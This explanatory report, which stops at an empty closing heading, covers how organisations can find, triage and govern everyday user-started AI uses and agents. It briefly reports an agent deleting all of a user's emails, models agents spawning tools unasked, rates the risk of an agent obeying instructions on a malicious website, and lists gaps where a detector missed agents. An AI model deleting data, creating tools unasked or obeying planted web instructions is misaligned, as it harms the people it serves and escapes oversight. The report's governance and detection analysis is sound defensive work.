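# Risk review for everyday AI use: how to govern many small deployments started by users

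## Why project-based risk review does not fit everyday AI use

Risk review is the process by which an organisation decides whether a use of artificial intelligence (AI) may go ahead, and on what conditions. It usually deals with projects. A team proposes a system, reviewers assess the proposal, and someone with authority approves it, refuses it or sends it back. Much AI use at work is now user-initiated, meaning that the person who wants the result starts without a project, budget or formal proposal. For example, an employee types a request into a chatbot, saves a set of instructions for colleagues to reuse, or lets an agent sort a mailbox. An agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out. Project-based review fits user-initiated uses badly because it begins with a proposal.

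### The conventional review, step by step

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sets out the usual sequence, adapted from ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart. The organisation first defines the scope by writing down what the system is for, who will use it, where it will operate and where its boundaries lie, and decides how much risk it will accept. Reviewers then identify the sources of harm, the events that could set them off and the controls already in place. They estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, then compare those estimates with the level of risk the organisation set and reach a decision. If a risk is too high, the team reduces it until it becomes acceptable. Monitoring continues alongside these steps, often as a periodic re-review.

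In mature industries the criteria can be exact. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can use such a number because they know what the aircraft is and can count the hours it flies.

Microsoft (2022) published the form its teams use to carry out these steps for AI. It opens with fields for the system's name, the team's name, the authors and the reviewers, followed by planned dates for seven stages from planning to retirement. The team lists the intended uses and answers eight questions about each, including who might benefit or suffer and what role people will play. Later sections cover foreseeable failures, misuse and mitigations, and include space for signatures. The team must update the assessment at least once a year,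 whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage. In the accompanying standard, Microsoft also requires the reviewers' approval before development starts.

In *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard v2*, Whitman, Atkinson and Garland completed this form for GovGPT, a New Zealand pilot of a chatbot for government information. A chief information security officer, a solutions lead and a business analyst wrote it, and the head of AI and a senior lawyer reviewed it. The schedule ran from planning in July 2024 to deployment that October.

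Project-based risk review assumes that someone can describe the system's boundaries, and that a team knows the system and will still be there to carry out the mitigations. It also assumes that the organisation can reject the system before a set launch date, and that cases are few enough for several people to spend days on each.

In late 2024, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2025) had 21 government agencies try out a draft assessment. An official answered three opening sections, and if every risk was rated low, the assessment could end there. Otherwise, eight more sections followed. The DTA's *Context, data and rationale* lists 43 assessments over three months. Fourteen went beyond the opening sections, and none of those reached the end. In the 23 survey responses, nearly half the assessments had taken five or more people, and 70% of respondents said completing the document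 took one to five days. Legal teams usually needed at least several weeks to give advice, according to the DTA's *Findings and recommendations*.

The unfinished assessments are limited evidence against the draft tool, because the pilot was short and voluntary and agencies often put other work first. In close to two-thirds of the responses, officials said the tool helped identify risks that existing processes would not have captured. The case against reviewing every AI use this way is that it takes too much work and does not suit small, everyday uses.

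### How common AI use at work is

Gallup's running tracker, *Artificial Intelligence*, shows that by August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. A year earlier, Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* put these figures at 45%, 23% and 10%.

Most everyday AI use is ordinary office work. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 51% of AI users wrote or edited with it, 49% searched or did research, and 39% wanted general help with a problem. Only 16% used it for automation, rising to 21% among frequent users. Kemp's November article for Gallup, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), adds that frequent users report spending less time on searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. People already had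 these tasks, and hardly anyone would open a project to change how they draft an email.

Other surveys, which use different definitions, give somewhat lower figures. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 US adults and found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least monthly. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports almost the same share for May 2026 from a national tracker, which also estimates that generative AI took up 6.3% of all work hours. If users work average hours, they spend about one work hour in seven using it.

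Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of workers estimate that AI saves them eight or more hours a week, and that this group accounts for more than half of all the hours saved. If new uses are similarly concentrated, a small group of enthusiasts will produce a large share of the uses that reviewers have to assess. That is a guess, because all these surveys count people and do not measure how many new uses those people start in a week.

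### Four kinds of use

The smallest kind of everyday use is a single chat prompt, such as when a customer service employee pastes a complaint into a chatbot and asks for a polite reply. A saved assistant is a chatbot with stored instructions and perhaps some reference documents. The same employee might make one that drafts replies in the company's style and share it with thirty colleagues. A scheduled automation runs without anyone starting it. For example, it might read the past week's complaints every Monday, sort them by cause and write the totals into a spreadsheet.

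The last kind is an agent acting with its user's permissions. If an employee tells it to clear the backlog of complaints, it can read the mailbox, look up orders, send replies and delete messages, because the employee can. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how such software repeatedly plans how to make progress on the task, acts with the tools available and observes the outcome. The paper's examples include Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which uses a computer for office work, and Microsoft's Scout, which coordinates tasks in the background with context from chat, email, calendar and contacts. It also mentions an accident in which Meta's alignment director, whose field is making AI systems behave as intended, watched an agent built on the open-source framework OpenClaw delete all her emails.

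### What breaks when use is continuous, small or started by a user

Continuous use has no launch date, so it doesn't give an organisation a fixed object to refuse or a moment when refusing is still easy. An employee gives a chatbot one prompt, then a slightly different one, and one day enters a complaint that contains medical details. A saved assistant changes whenever its maker edits the instructions, and an automation changes whenever different material arrives in the mailbox. All four kinds of use change when the supplier replaces the underlying model.

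Microsoft's rule on re-review suits a product with releases. For a chatbot, it would require either one review a year, which would miss nearly all new tasks, or a review of every new task, which could mean several a day for a single user. In the Australian pilot, the draft rules called for reassessment after material changes, but the Digital Transformation Agency could not test that step because no use changed enough in three months to require it.

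A review can also be out of proportion to a small use. Some of the work hardly shrinks with the size of the use, because one person has to describe it, another has to understand the description, and someone has to keep the record. If a saved assistant spares its maker ten minutes a week, six hours of review would take as much time as the assistant saves in 36 weeks. An employee who foresees this has a good reason not to ask for a review.

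Small uses of AI can still be risky. A one-line prompt can contain a patient's file, and an agent that took five minutes to set up may be able to write to every customer, so an organisation cannot exempt a use just because it was quick to build. It also has to decide what counts as one case. A hundred prompts about a hundred complaints might be one use or a hundred, and project-based review has no rule for deciding, because a project already comes with a defined name and boundary.

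A deployment started by a user has no project team. In a project, the people who describe the system also know its weak points and carry out the mitigations. Reviewers also learn about projects because someone has to approve the money, staff or access to data they need. A user who already has a chatbot licence doesn't have to request any of these. The same is true of agents. Reid and colleagues observe that suppliers are building them into everyday productivity tools, which gives non-technical staff access to them by default. Some of the resulting use will be shadow AI, meaning AI used for work without the organisation's approval or knowledge.

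Even a conscientious user is a poor substitute for a team. Microsoft has its reviewers confirm that an assessment benefitted from different kinds of expertise, such as engineering, design and data science, which one person cannot supply. In the Australian pilot, 43% of survey responses named the risk assessment as particularly challenging. Participants told the Digital Transformation Agency that the officials completing it "don't know what they don't know". An accountant who has written a useful prompt would probably do no better, and may have little guidance. Only 26% of US employees told Gallup in August 2026 that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI.

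A single project review of the chatbot, like the one the GovGPT team carried out, can settle where the data go, who can read them and what the supplier has promised. That review cannot easily cover whatever people do with the chatbot, because users decide much of its intended use afterwards. Ziosi and colleagues see the same problem more broadly in general-purpose AI, whose capabilities depend on context, prompts and connected tools. They also find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A review of the tool is still worth having, but it does not establish which uses the organisation has accepted.

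### Systems whose activities nobody can list

Agents make this worse. In an August 2026 Gradient Institute report for the Australian government's industry department, Reid and colleagues argue that conventional risk management requires each new activity to be assessed before deployment, with its scope fully listed. An agent with a broad remit chooses its activities while it runs, so nobody can list them beforehand, and the same request may lead to different behaviour on different days. The assessor is therefore asked to approve behaviour that no one can describe in advance, and declines. Reid and colleagues say this is why many agentic systems never get past experimentation.

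A hypothetical agent that picks one of 20 tools at each of ten steps has 20¹⁰ possible sequences, about ten trillion, without counting the different things it might write in an email. Reviewers do not need to inspect every sequence if they can rule out the dangerous ones as a group. Organisations usually try something like this by restricting the agent's possible actions until the system fits a traditional assessment. Reid and colleagues accept that this works for some purposes, but it pushes the agent towards narrow, procedural tasks and gives up much of the flexibility that made it attractive. They suggest some alternatives, such as approving an agent's plans instead of the agent, but leave the problem open.

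The evidence about current practice comes from consultations with a selection of companies, including insurers, financial firms and online marketplaces, and does not include a count of the systems that stalled. The argument is stronger than this evidence because it does not depend on how many systems stalled. If approval requires a complete list of activities and no such list can exist, an honest assessor will refuse approval.

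However, an assessor can only refuse projects that people submit for review. Reid and colleagues note that consumers can "self-approve" an agent without going through a risk or compliance function. An employee who finds an agent already switched on in the office software is in much the same position, regardless of company policy. A strict assessor may therefore stop a carefully prepared project while a colleague uses a similar agent that no one has reviewed.

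### An illustrative firm

Even if every user asked for a review and every assessor were willing, the assessors might still lack the time. In an invented example, a firm's staff start 400 new small uses of AI a week, a full review takes 6 hours, and the reviewers have 150 hours a week between them. A new use might be a new assistant or a new kind of task for the chatbot, but not a repetition of an old one. Six hours seems short compared with the days that Australian officials reported, though calendar days are not the same as hours of labour.

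Reviewing every use in full would take 400 × 6 = 2,400 hours a week, sixteen times the hours the firm has. The reviewers can finish 25 uses a week, so the backlog grows by 375 a week. After ten weeks 3,750 uses are waiting, and a use submitted then would wait 150 weeks. Doubling the number of reviewers would still leave 350 uses a week unreviewed. An annual re-review would add up to 400 more cases a week from the second year, depending on how many uses were still active.

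In a real firm, the queue would never get that long because people would stop submitting their uses and go ahead without review. To keep pace with 400 new uses a week, the reviewers could spend an average of 22.5 minutes on each, which is too little for a legal opinion or even a careful reading of an agent's permissions. Alternatively, they could spend the full six hours on one use in sixteen and none on the rest, but they would need a way to tell which uses to review.

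## Finding AI uses that nobody registered

Reviewers can prioritise AI uses only if the organisation knows they exist. Organisations usually keep an inventory for this purpose, listing the owner, data and permissions of each use. In *Where to look for generative AI risks*, Stackpole reports that MIT researchers who interviewed 62 data and technology executives advise companies to record each generative AI tool's underlying model, how its standing instructions are designed and maintained, which data it connects to, and where a person must check the work.

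An organisation can ask people to declare their uses, automatically register whatever they build on a company platform, search its network and purchasing records, or look for AI software on employees' computers. All of these methods miss some uses, and how many they miss depends partly on how many people would rather not disclose what they use.

### How much use stays hidden

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. In the survey, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% avoided revealing when they had used it (as quoted in Canale and Soulis, 2026, *Detecting Shadow AI*). The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*), and the sample included more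 than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

If both shares refer to the same workers, at least 17% hid their use without admitting to any breach. Some people apparently hide their AI use because they fear looking lazy or replaceable, and an amnesty for rule-breakers would not address that fear. A 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn, which Canale and Soulis also quote, similarly found that 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks.

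More recent press reports give figures in the same range. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned tools. The surveys used different questions, so the figures do not form a trend.

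Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Leaders at 26 of the 27 reported shadow AI, and one leader guessed that 80 or 90% of people used it. Most of it was drafting, summarising, research and some coding. Approved tools such as Microsoft Copilot reduced shadow AI use but did not end it.

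Nobody in these interviews reported a shadow agent, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because managers can report only the ones they know about. One interviewee said that staff had built their own document-search assistants, and that the organisation found out only when the makers wanted to share them. The organisation would not have found out about an assistant whose maker kept it private.

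A search for unapproved products would miss some of the unassessed use. Suppliers switched on AI features in software the organisation had already approved, and employees used approved tools on data they were allowed to see, but in ways nobody had assessed.

### Declarations, and the precedent of spreadsheets

Banks had a similar problem long before chatbots, because their staff build spreadsheets that parts of the business come to rely on. *Controlling End User Computing Applications* (Chambers and Hamill, 2008) describes an attempt to list these spreadsheets at a mid-sized international bank, after auditors remarked on how heavily the accounts depended on complex ones.

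The project team sent every manager a template and asked them to list only critical applications. An application was critical if, for example, it fed financial or regulatory reports, guided large investments, ran a core function or went outside the bank. The team chose not to rank spreadsheets by complexity, because even a simple one can lose a great deal of money where single transactions exceed €1 billion. The same reasoning applies to AI prompts, since even a one-line prompt can cause a large loss.

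The exercise gave the bank its first overall view of these tools and a first estimate of the risk. The team could also report the share of each department's critical applications that had no quality check. But managers needed a lot of chasing, and they declared too many or too few applications because they found it hard to judge which were critical. The team also found several highly critical applications that nobody had listed because no one felt they owned them. Staff had used some tools for so long that they no longer thought of them as applications.

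Then the executives changed, support for central coordination disappeared and the bank suspended the project. Neither the IT department nor the operational risk department was willing to run it. Chambers and Hamill concluded that getting the organisation to agree on who would act on the findings was harder than discovery.

Later attempts suggest that declarations work better when they are easy to make and someone follows up. *A Practical Approach to Managing Spreadsheet Risk in a Global Business* (2010) describes an online register where owners could quickly add or update entries and line managers could see what their teams relied on. Combined with training and monitoring, the register improved the inventory "considerably", but this is a consultant's judgement of a client's results, given without figures. In *Defining and Adopting an End User Computing Policy* (2019), 85% of the applications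 were in seven departments. If AI uses cluster in the same way, it makes sense to start by talking to a few teams that use AI heavily.

Software can do some of the searching. According to *Managing Critical Spreadsheets in a Compliant Environment* (2008), discovery tools can list each spreadsheet's owner, location, last change, external links and number of formulas. In *Automating Spreadsheet Discovery & Risk Assessment*, Perry (2008) argues that without such tools an inventory often becomes a one-off project. Perry worked for a company that sold discovery tools, but the bank's experience supports the point. Chambers and Hamill expected these tools to help find spreadsheets but to be little help in judging which ones mattered.

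AI use can be harder to find than spreadsheets. A prompt typed into a free website may leave the employer only a line in a web log, whereas a spreadsheet file usually stays on a company drive, where someone can find it later.

### How the US government counts common tools

An inventory needs a rule for what counts as one entry. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), has US federal agencies report some AI uses individually and others in consolidated form. Agencies report AI in commercial off-the-shelf products in consolidated form because OMB considers it impracticable to list every instance. They may not omit these uses, and must certify each year that they exist.

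Grouping uses into a single entry is a sensible way to handle a hundred prompts about a hundred complaints. But a consolidated entry can record that an agency has an office chatbot without recording what anyone does with it. Grouping works much better for a chatbot that only returns text than for an agent sold in the same package that can send email.

Even the individual entries have been unreliable. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies and recommended that 15 of them add required information and align their data with the guidance. The news site FedScoop reports that the 2024 inventory grew from an initial count of 1,700 uses to 2,133. It also found that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-recognition service, was in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 list. The FBI may have stopped using it, but the list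 did not show whether it had. FedScoop also reports that agencies left the category blank for a significant portion of uses in the 2025 inventory.

### Records that do not depend on the user

If people build their AI tools on a company's own platform, the platform can register each tool, so the company doesn't have to rely on people to declare them. Microsoft's agent registry is a commercial example. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for software teams. Developers already send records of their calls to language models to monitoring services such as LangSmith and Datadog. A program would scan those records and register any AI system missing from the inventory, without reading source code or prompts. It could find only systems that someone had connected to the monitoring service, so it would catch an engineer's undocumented feature but miss an accountant's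 assistant on a personal account.

Network records cover more people. A web gateway or cloud access broker (software that checks traffic between employees and online services) compares the addresses employees visit with a catalogue of known applications. Canale and Soulis report that Microsoft's catalogue has more than 31,000 applications. Microsoft's discovery tool cannot find an application that is missing from the catalogue. The method works well for chatbots used in a browser on the office network. It does not show which program opened a connection, so an approved application and a home-made script look alike if they use the same AI supplier. It also misses models that run entirely on a laptop, and any AI use on laptops away from the office unless they have the company's proxy software.

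Purchasing records can reveal subscriptions, including any that employees claim as expenses, but not free accounts. This is a serious gap because, in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, with some using both. Purchasing records also miss AI features that a supplier adds to a product the company already pays for, since the invoice doesn't change.

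### Why unapproved tools might multiply

Canale and Soulis argue that agents could make the hidden part grow faster, and they set out a simple model of how. In ordinary shadow IT, meaning any technology that the IT department has not approved, employees acquire tools one at a time. Let Sₜ be the number of unapproved tools in month t, Aₜ the number of employees who use them, κ the number each of those employees acquires per month, and δ the share of tools that disappear each month because someone removes or abandons them. Then

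Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Sₜ + κAₜ

Once all N employees have adopted such tools, the total levels off at κN/δ.

Agents change two things. An employee with an agent can have it write a script or automation in minutes, so the monthly number per user, now ρ, is much larger than κ. Some of the results are also agents, or call one, and can make further tools without anyone asking. If a share φ of the stock Xₜ is of this kind and each member creates σ new tools a month, then

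Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ

The total still levels off if σφ is smaller than δ. If σφ is larger, the total grows exponentially, because tools produce new tools faster than the organisation removes old ones.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who all use an agent, and it starts with no unapproved tools. Each employee creates one tool every two months (ρ = 0.5), so together they create 500 a month. A fifth of all tools can create others, and each of that fifth creates one every two months, so σφ = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

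| After | 5% of tools retired each month | 15% of tools retired each month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7,959 | 4,596 |
| 24 months | 22,251 | 7,080 |
| 36 months | 47,918 | 8,422 |

The number of tools grows without limit if the company retires 5% of them each month, but approaches 10,000, or ten per employee, if it retires 15%. At that level, people add 500 tools a month and existing tools add 1,000, so the company has to retire 1,500 a month to keep the total constant.

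The company could get the same figures as in the right-hand column by keeping retirement at 5% and preventing tools from making other tools. The growth factor is 0.95 either way, but the company would eventually have to retire only 500 tools a month. On these assumptions, limiting what tools can do takes much less work than finding them afterwards.

The model is useful for deciding what to measure, but not for forecasting. Because it is linear, it does not account for employees running out of useful tasks or the company running out of computing budget. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, and they do not claim that any organisation is past the threshold. In the example, at 5% retirement, the threshold is reached when each tool that can make other tools produces one every four months. Whether real automations reproduce at anything like that rate is an open question, and they may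 hardly do so at all.

### Detecting agents on the user's computer

Retiring a tool deliberately requires finding it first. An agent on a laptop holds a connection to a remote service and runs commands between messages, but Canale and Soulis explain why a detector needs more than this pattern to spot one. They separate a program's behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections, from its identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts.

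Two scripts can behave identically even though only one is an AI agent. The agent contacts a language model every few seconds and passes commands to the computer, while the other script is ordinary automation that does the same with a public index of software packages. Canale and Soulis call the two behavioural twins. A detector that looks only at behaviour must treat them alike, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the other script. They concede that this point is trivial, but it matters because ordinary developer tools come close to being twins. Installing a package with npm, a standard tool for programmers, also opens encrypted connections and runs commands. Finer signals, such as the rhythm in which a model streams its reply, might still separate agents from ordinary automation, but they did not test those.

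Their own program, Agent Detector, combines both kinds of evidence. It runs on Windows and looks for a process that contacts a known AI service and has also started a command shell, which lets software give the computer instructions. It also checks for traces such as installed products and configuration files, and relies on a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 AI service entries.

The test used 12 synthetic agents, which contacted real services with invalid keys and ran harmless commands. It also included three AI components that were not agents, such as a script that called a model but had no tools, and nine harmless programs, three of which were behavioural twins. Everything ran five times on one laptop. The test compared Agent Detector with a search for product names and with two rules based on behaviour. For runs with an ordinary user's permissions, the table shows the majority result.

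| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | AI components found (of 3) | False alarms (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of script-running programs | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation. The search for product names had no chance, because home-made agents have none.

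Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the perfect score overstates how well Agent Detector works. They had corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results on the same test. It found two of the agents in only three out of five runs. Every scan also ran within seconds of the agent starting, when the evidence was fresh. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of agents found runs from 74% to 100%.

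Agent Detector's main weakness was timing. One agent made a call every ten seconds and closed its connection after five seconds, as real software often does. Agent Detector found it in 15 of 40 random scans, or 38%. The program normally scans once an hour. If scans are independent, it has a 98% chance of detecting an agent that works like this for eight hours in a day. If the agent works for only ten minutes a day, the chance is about 6% per day, and the agent would still have more than a one-in-four chance of going undetected after 20 working days.

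That agent used Anthropic, which publishes network addresses reserved for its service. Other suppliers share addresses with unrelated websites, so Agent Detector can identify a connection to them only while Windows keeps a record of the name it looked up. In the tests, Windows kept that record for no more than five minutes. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that keeps one connection to such a supplier open all afternoon. Agent Detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary.

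It ignores browser connections by design and leaves them to network tools. As a result, it cannot find prompts and saved assistants used on websites, which are the most common everyday uses, or automations that run on a supplier's servers.

### Detection and employees' privacy

Better detection generally means watching people more closely. Continuous monitoring would catch the five-second agent, but it would also log far more of what employees do. Canale and Soulis chose to collect less, so Agent Detector does not read prompts, conversations or the contents of files, and it stores the name of a secret key but not its value. When it finds an unapproved tool, it does not block it but shows the user a notice with a link to the company's AI policy, whereas Microsoft's comparable scans of employees' computers run silently.

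Even this limited record is personal, because hourly notes that someone's agent is active gradually show when that person works. Under European data protection law, the employer needs a legal basis for collecting the data and may collect only what is necessary. In Canale and Soulis's reading, clicking "accept" on the notice does not count as consent, because an employee is rarely free to refuse. French employers must tell staff about this kind of monitoring beforehand, and those with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council.

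The restraint also limits what a risk reviewer can learn from a scan. It can identify the tool, the user and the machine, but not the purpose of the use or whether anyone checks the results. Someone still has to ask the employee, who will probably answer more openly if the first contact was a visible notice rather than a secret report.

### Whether to ban instead

Since these uses are so hard to find and some have caused serious leaks, a company might prefer to forbid them. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) describes how three Samsung engineers gave ChatGPT confidential code and a meeting transcript within about twenty days of the company allowing it in 2023. Samsung then banned such tools. In 2026, an employee of a community bank used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The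 bank reported the event to the US securities regulator, blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to data.

Bello and Hastings nevertheless conclude from a model that prohibition leaves risk close to its baseline. They describe five levels of governance, from a ban to fully integrated controls, and calculate how much of the protection in published frameworks a company cannot enforce when employees use personal accounts. The gap starts at 0.77 and shrinks as the company adds technical controls from a list of seven:

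gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × share of the seven controls in place)

With all seven controls in place, the gap falls to 0.08. But Bello and Hastings define the ban level, which is also their baseline, as a written policy with no technical controls, so its share of controls is zero and its gap stays at 0.77. This result follows from their definitions and is not evidence of how employees respond to a ban. In the same formula, enforcing the ban with a web filter, one of the seven controls, would reduce the gap to 0.67, though the assumption that all seven controls matter equally is also a guess.

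The interviews by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues are better evidence, but their findings on blocking are mixed. The one organisation that reported no shadow AI credited early and comprehensive blocking. Leaders elsewhere doubted that blocking could work, because employees can photograph a screen or switch to their own phones, where the company can't see what they do. Employees at the first organisation might have been doing the same without its knowledge. Udinmwen's figure on secret use of banned tools shows that many people ignore bans. It doesn't show whether bans reduce use, because that would require a comparison with similar companies that have no bans.

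A written ban alone probably achieves little. Blocking AI tools on company machines probably has some effect, though nobody has measured how much. Blocking makes more sense for agents than for chatbots. An employee can get around a chatbot block by retyping a paragraph into a phone, but an agent on that phone is much less useful if company mail and files open only on company machines. Several of the Australian organisations restricted public chatbots only after giving staff an approved one. This moves much of the use to the approved tool, where the company can see it, but the company then has a long list of mostly harmless uses to sort.

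## Sorting uses by risk so that most need no reviewer

An organisation with many AI uses, most of them harmless, needs an easy way to pick out the few that could do serious harm. The usual proposal is triage. The person who wants to start a use answers intake questions, and a scoring rule uses the answers to assign the use to a risk tier. The tier determines how much review the use receives and which duties apply, such as keeping a log or waiting for a legal opinion. In the lowest permitted tier, called self-service, the user records the use and may start without waiting for a reviewer.

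Recent schemes share this outline but use different questions and combine the answers differently, so the same office assistant can start immediately under one scheme but need extra controls under another.

### What to ask the user

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) proposes a short online form in which each question is tied to a possible risk (Mills, Bickford and colleagues, 2026, *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model*). Software then routes the request according to how much damage a failure would do, whether the company has seen a similar use before, and whether it already has safeguards in place. A moderately risky but familiar use can therefore move faster than an unfamiliar one. Mills and colleagues do not publish the questions or explain how the answers combine, so a company that copied the idea would have to work out the routing itself.

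Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) publish both the questions and the rule in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. Their scheme covers agents that an organisation creates for itself, including simple question-answering assistants. The user scores twelve dimensions from 1 to 3. For action authority, an agent scores 1 if it only reads or advises, 2 if it creates or changes content, and 3 if it can carry out transactions. Other dimensions include the sensitivity of the data, the number of people a failure could affect, whether anyone can undo the agent's actions, and how much information the agent retains. The user also picks one of five autonomy levels, from L1, where a person directs every action, to L5, where a person can only watch.

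GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, starts from what an agent can do, such as searching the internet, running code, changing files or making payments. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), Khoo, Foo and Lee link each capability to a set of risks in a shared register. They prefer capabilities to a list of tools because many tools do the same job and one tool can do several. They also argue that laypeople find actions easier to think about. That helps when there is no project team. An accountant can probably say whether an assistant can send email, but may not know how to score its "temporal coupling", the TrustX dimension for actions that set off further actions.

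But two uses of the same capability can carry different risks. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, point out that the same model can summarise a film review for someone's private reading or summarise a legal contract, and a false summary of the contract could do much more harm. They want an assessment to cover the purpose, the people who will use the output, the data, the model and the prompt. They also warn that no one person is likely to know about all of these, and that users may not recognise the risks they are asked about. For everyday uses, a company could sensibly ask the employee only about the purpose, the data and the recipients, and fill in the facts about the model from its own records.

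### How the answers become a tier

The TrustX rule uses both the average and the highest of a use's dimension scores. A use is low risk if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5. It is medium risk if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5. A single score of 3, or autonomy level L5, makes it high risk. Autonomy levels L3 and L4 can raise a borderline case from low to medium.

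An agent that scores 1 on eleven dimensions and 3 on the twelfth has an average of (11 × 1 + 3) / 12 = 1.17, well below 1.5, but the single 3 puts it in the high tier. If the twelfth score is 2 instead, the average is 1.08 and the tier is medium. The average cannot help to separate medium from low under the rule Liu and colleagues publish, although they keep it because they think it does. An average above 1 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, and that score already decides the tier.

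In effect, the highest of the twelve scores determines the tier. Only one of the 531,441 (3¹²) possible sets of scores gives the low tier. None of the paper's seven example profiles is in the low tier; three are medium and four are high.

The argument for such a strict rule is that harmless features do not make a dangerous one safe. One example is a decision support system that only gives advice but reads regulated data, such as medical records. Its average is 1.42, so a rule based only on averages would have missed the one feature that needs attention. Liu and colleagues accept that critics may find the rule too restrictive, but argue that early warnings give developers time to build safeguards.

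A weighted score shows what they are worried about. *Recursive Governance* (2026) rates agents as follows:

score = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tools

Impact goes up to 10, autonomy up to 5 and the tool score up to 20, so the maximum total is 38. The middle tier starts at 15.2 and the top tier at 28.5. An agent with 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1 scores 0.6 × (2 × 1) + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2. This puts it in the lowest tier, which seems right because having many read-only tools is not very dangerous in itself.

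But if the same agent's impact rises to 10, the highest value on the scale, its score is still only 14, and it stays in the lowest tier. Multiplying impact by autonomy means assuming that a closely supervised agent can't do much harm, which is true only if the supervisor notices its mistakes.

In GovTech's scheme, the developer rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, without combining the ratings into one score. The organisation sets a threshold for each rating, and a risk that reaches both thresholds needs controls. Khoo and colleagues try this on an invented research agent that plans a search, reads the web and writes a report. The register lists 38 risks for it. For example, the agent could follow instructions on a malicious website, a risk they rate 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. With thresholds of 3 and 4, ten risks need controls, and the register attaches 17 controls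 to them.

Their other example is an agent that writes web applications for people who cannot program. Of its 48 initial risks, 25 remain. Some of the difference between the two examples comes from a lower likelihood threshold (3 instead of 4), so we can't tell from them how much the extra capabilities matter.

Rating 38 risks on two scales takes 76 judgements. A development team can manage that, but an employee with a simple assistant probably won't do it. The central team could rate the risks of common capabilities once and let employees reuse the ratings, which would be a form of advance approval.

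### What each tier requires

BCG's four lanes differ mainly in how long a user waits. "Self-service" is for common, low-risk uses, which follow standard good practice, go into the inventory and can start within hours. "Trust but verify" is for elevated risks that the company already knows how to handle. If the company extends an existing customer service chatbot to a new product line, for example, a reviewer looks only at what has changed. Review in this lane takes days. "Strategic review" brings in experts from several departments for high or novel risks, such as an assistant that drafts credit memos for small-business loans. The fourth lane is for prohibited uses, such as an agent that runs on a newly adopted model and can change customers' accounts without human approval.

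Mills and colleagues suggest that self-service could cover at least 75% of requests, quick review up to 20% and full review 5 to 15%. They give no data for these estimates, which come from BCG, a consultancy that sells advice on this kind of programme.

The TrustX tiers mostly determine which controls an agent needs. A low-risk agent needs documentation, basic human oversight and a log. A medium-risk agent also needs limits on its behaviour, closer monitoring and a way to shut it down quickly. A high-risk agent may need outside validation and board approval. Khoo and colleagues similarly divide controls into those that every system must have, those that teams should adopt or adapt, and those recommended for high-risk systems. Under either scheme, a use could need several controls without waiting for a person to review it, if the controls are already built into the software.

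### Scoring a meeting summariser

BCG's example of self-service is an assistant that summarises internal meetings and drafts follow-up emails for the organiser to send. TrustX has no such example, but its definitions make it hard for this assistant to avoid the medium tier. Internal or confidential data scores 2, and so does creating content, which probably includes drafting an email. If the other ten scores are 1, the average is 14 / 12 = 1.17, which is medium. The assistant would still be medium without the emails, because the meetings are internal.

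If someone uses the summariser in a meeting about a colleague's illness, the data may count as regulated and score 3. That would put the summariser in the high tier, which also includes self-driving cars.

BCG's answer seems better for an ordinary meeting, because the organiser was there, reads the draft and can delete it. Nearly all office work involves internal information, so a rule that rates it a medium risk barely separates one office use from another. A company could fix this by scoring internal data as 1 when it has already approved the tool for such data. The illness case is harder, because BCG's description of the summariser leaves out what the meetings are about, and an intake form could easily do the same.

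### Missed risks and overloaded reviewers

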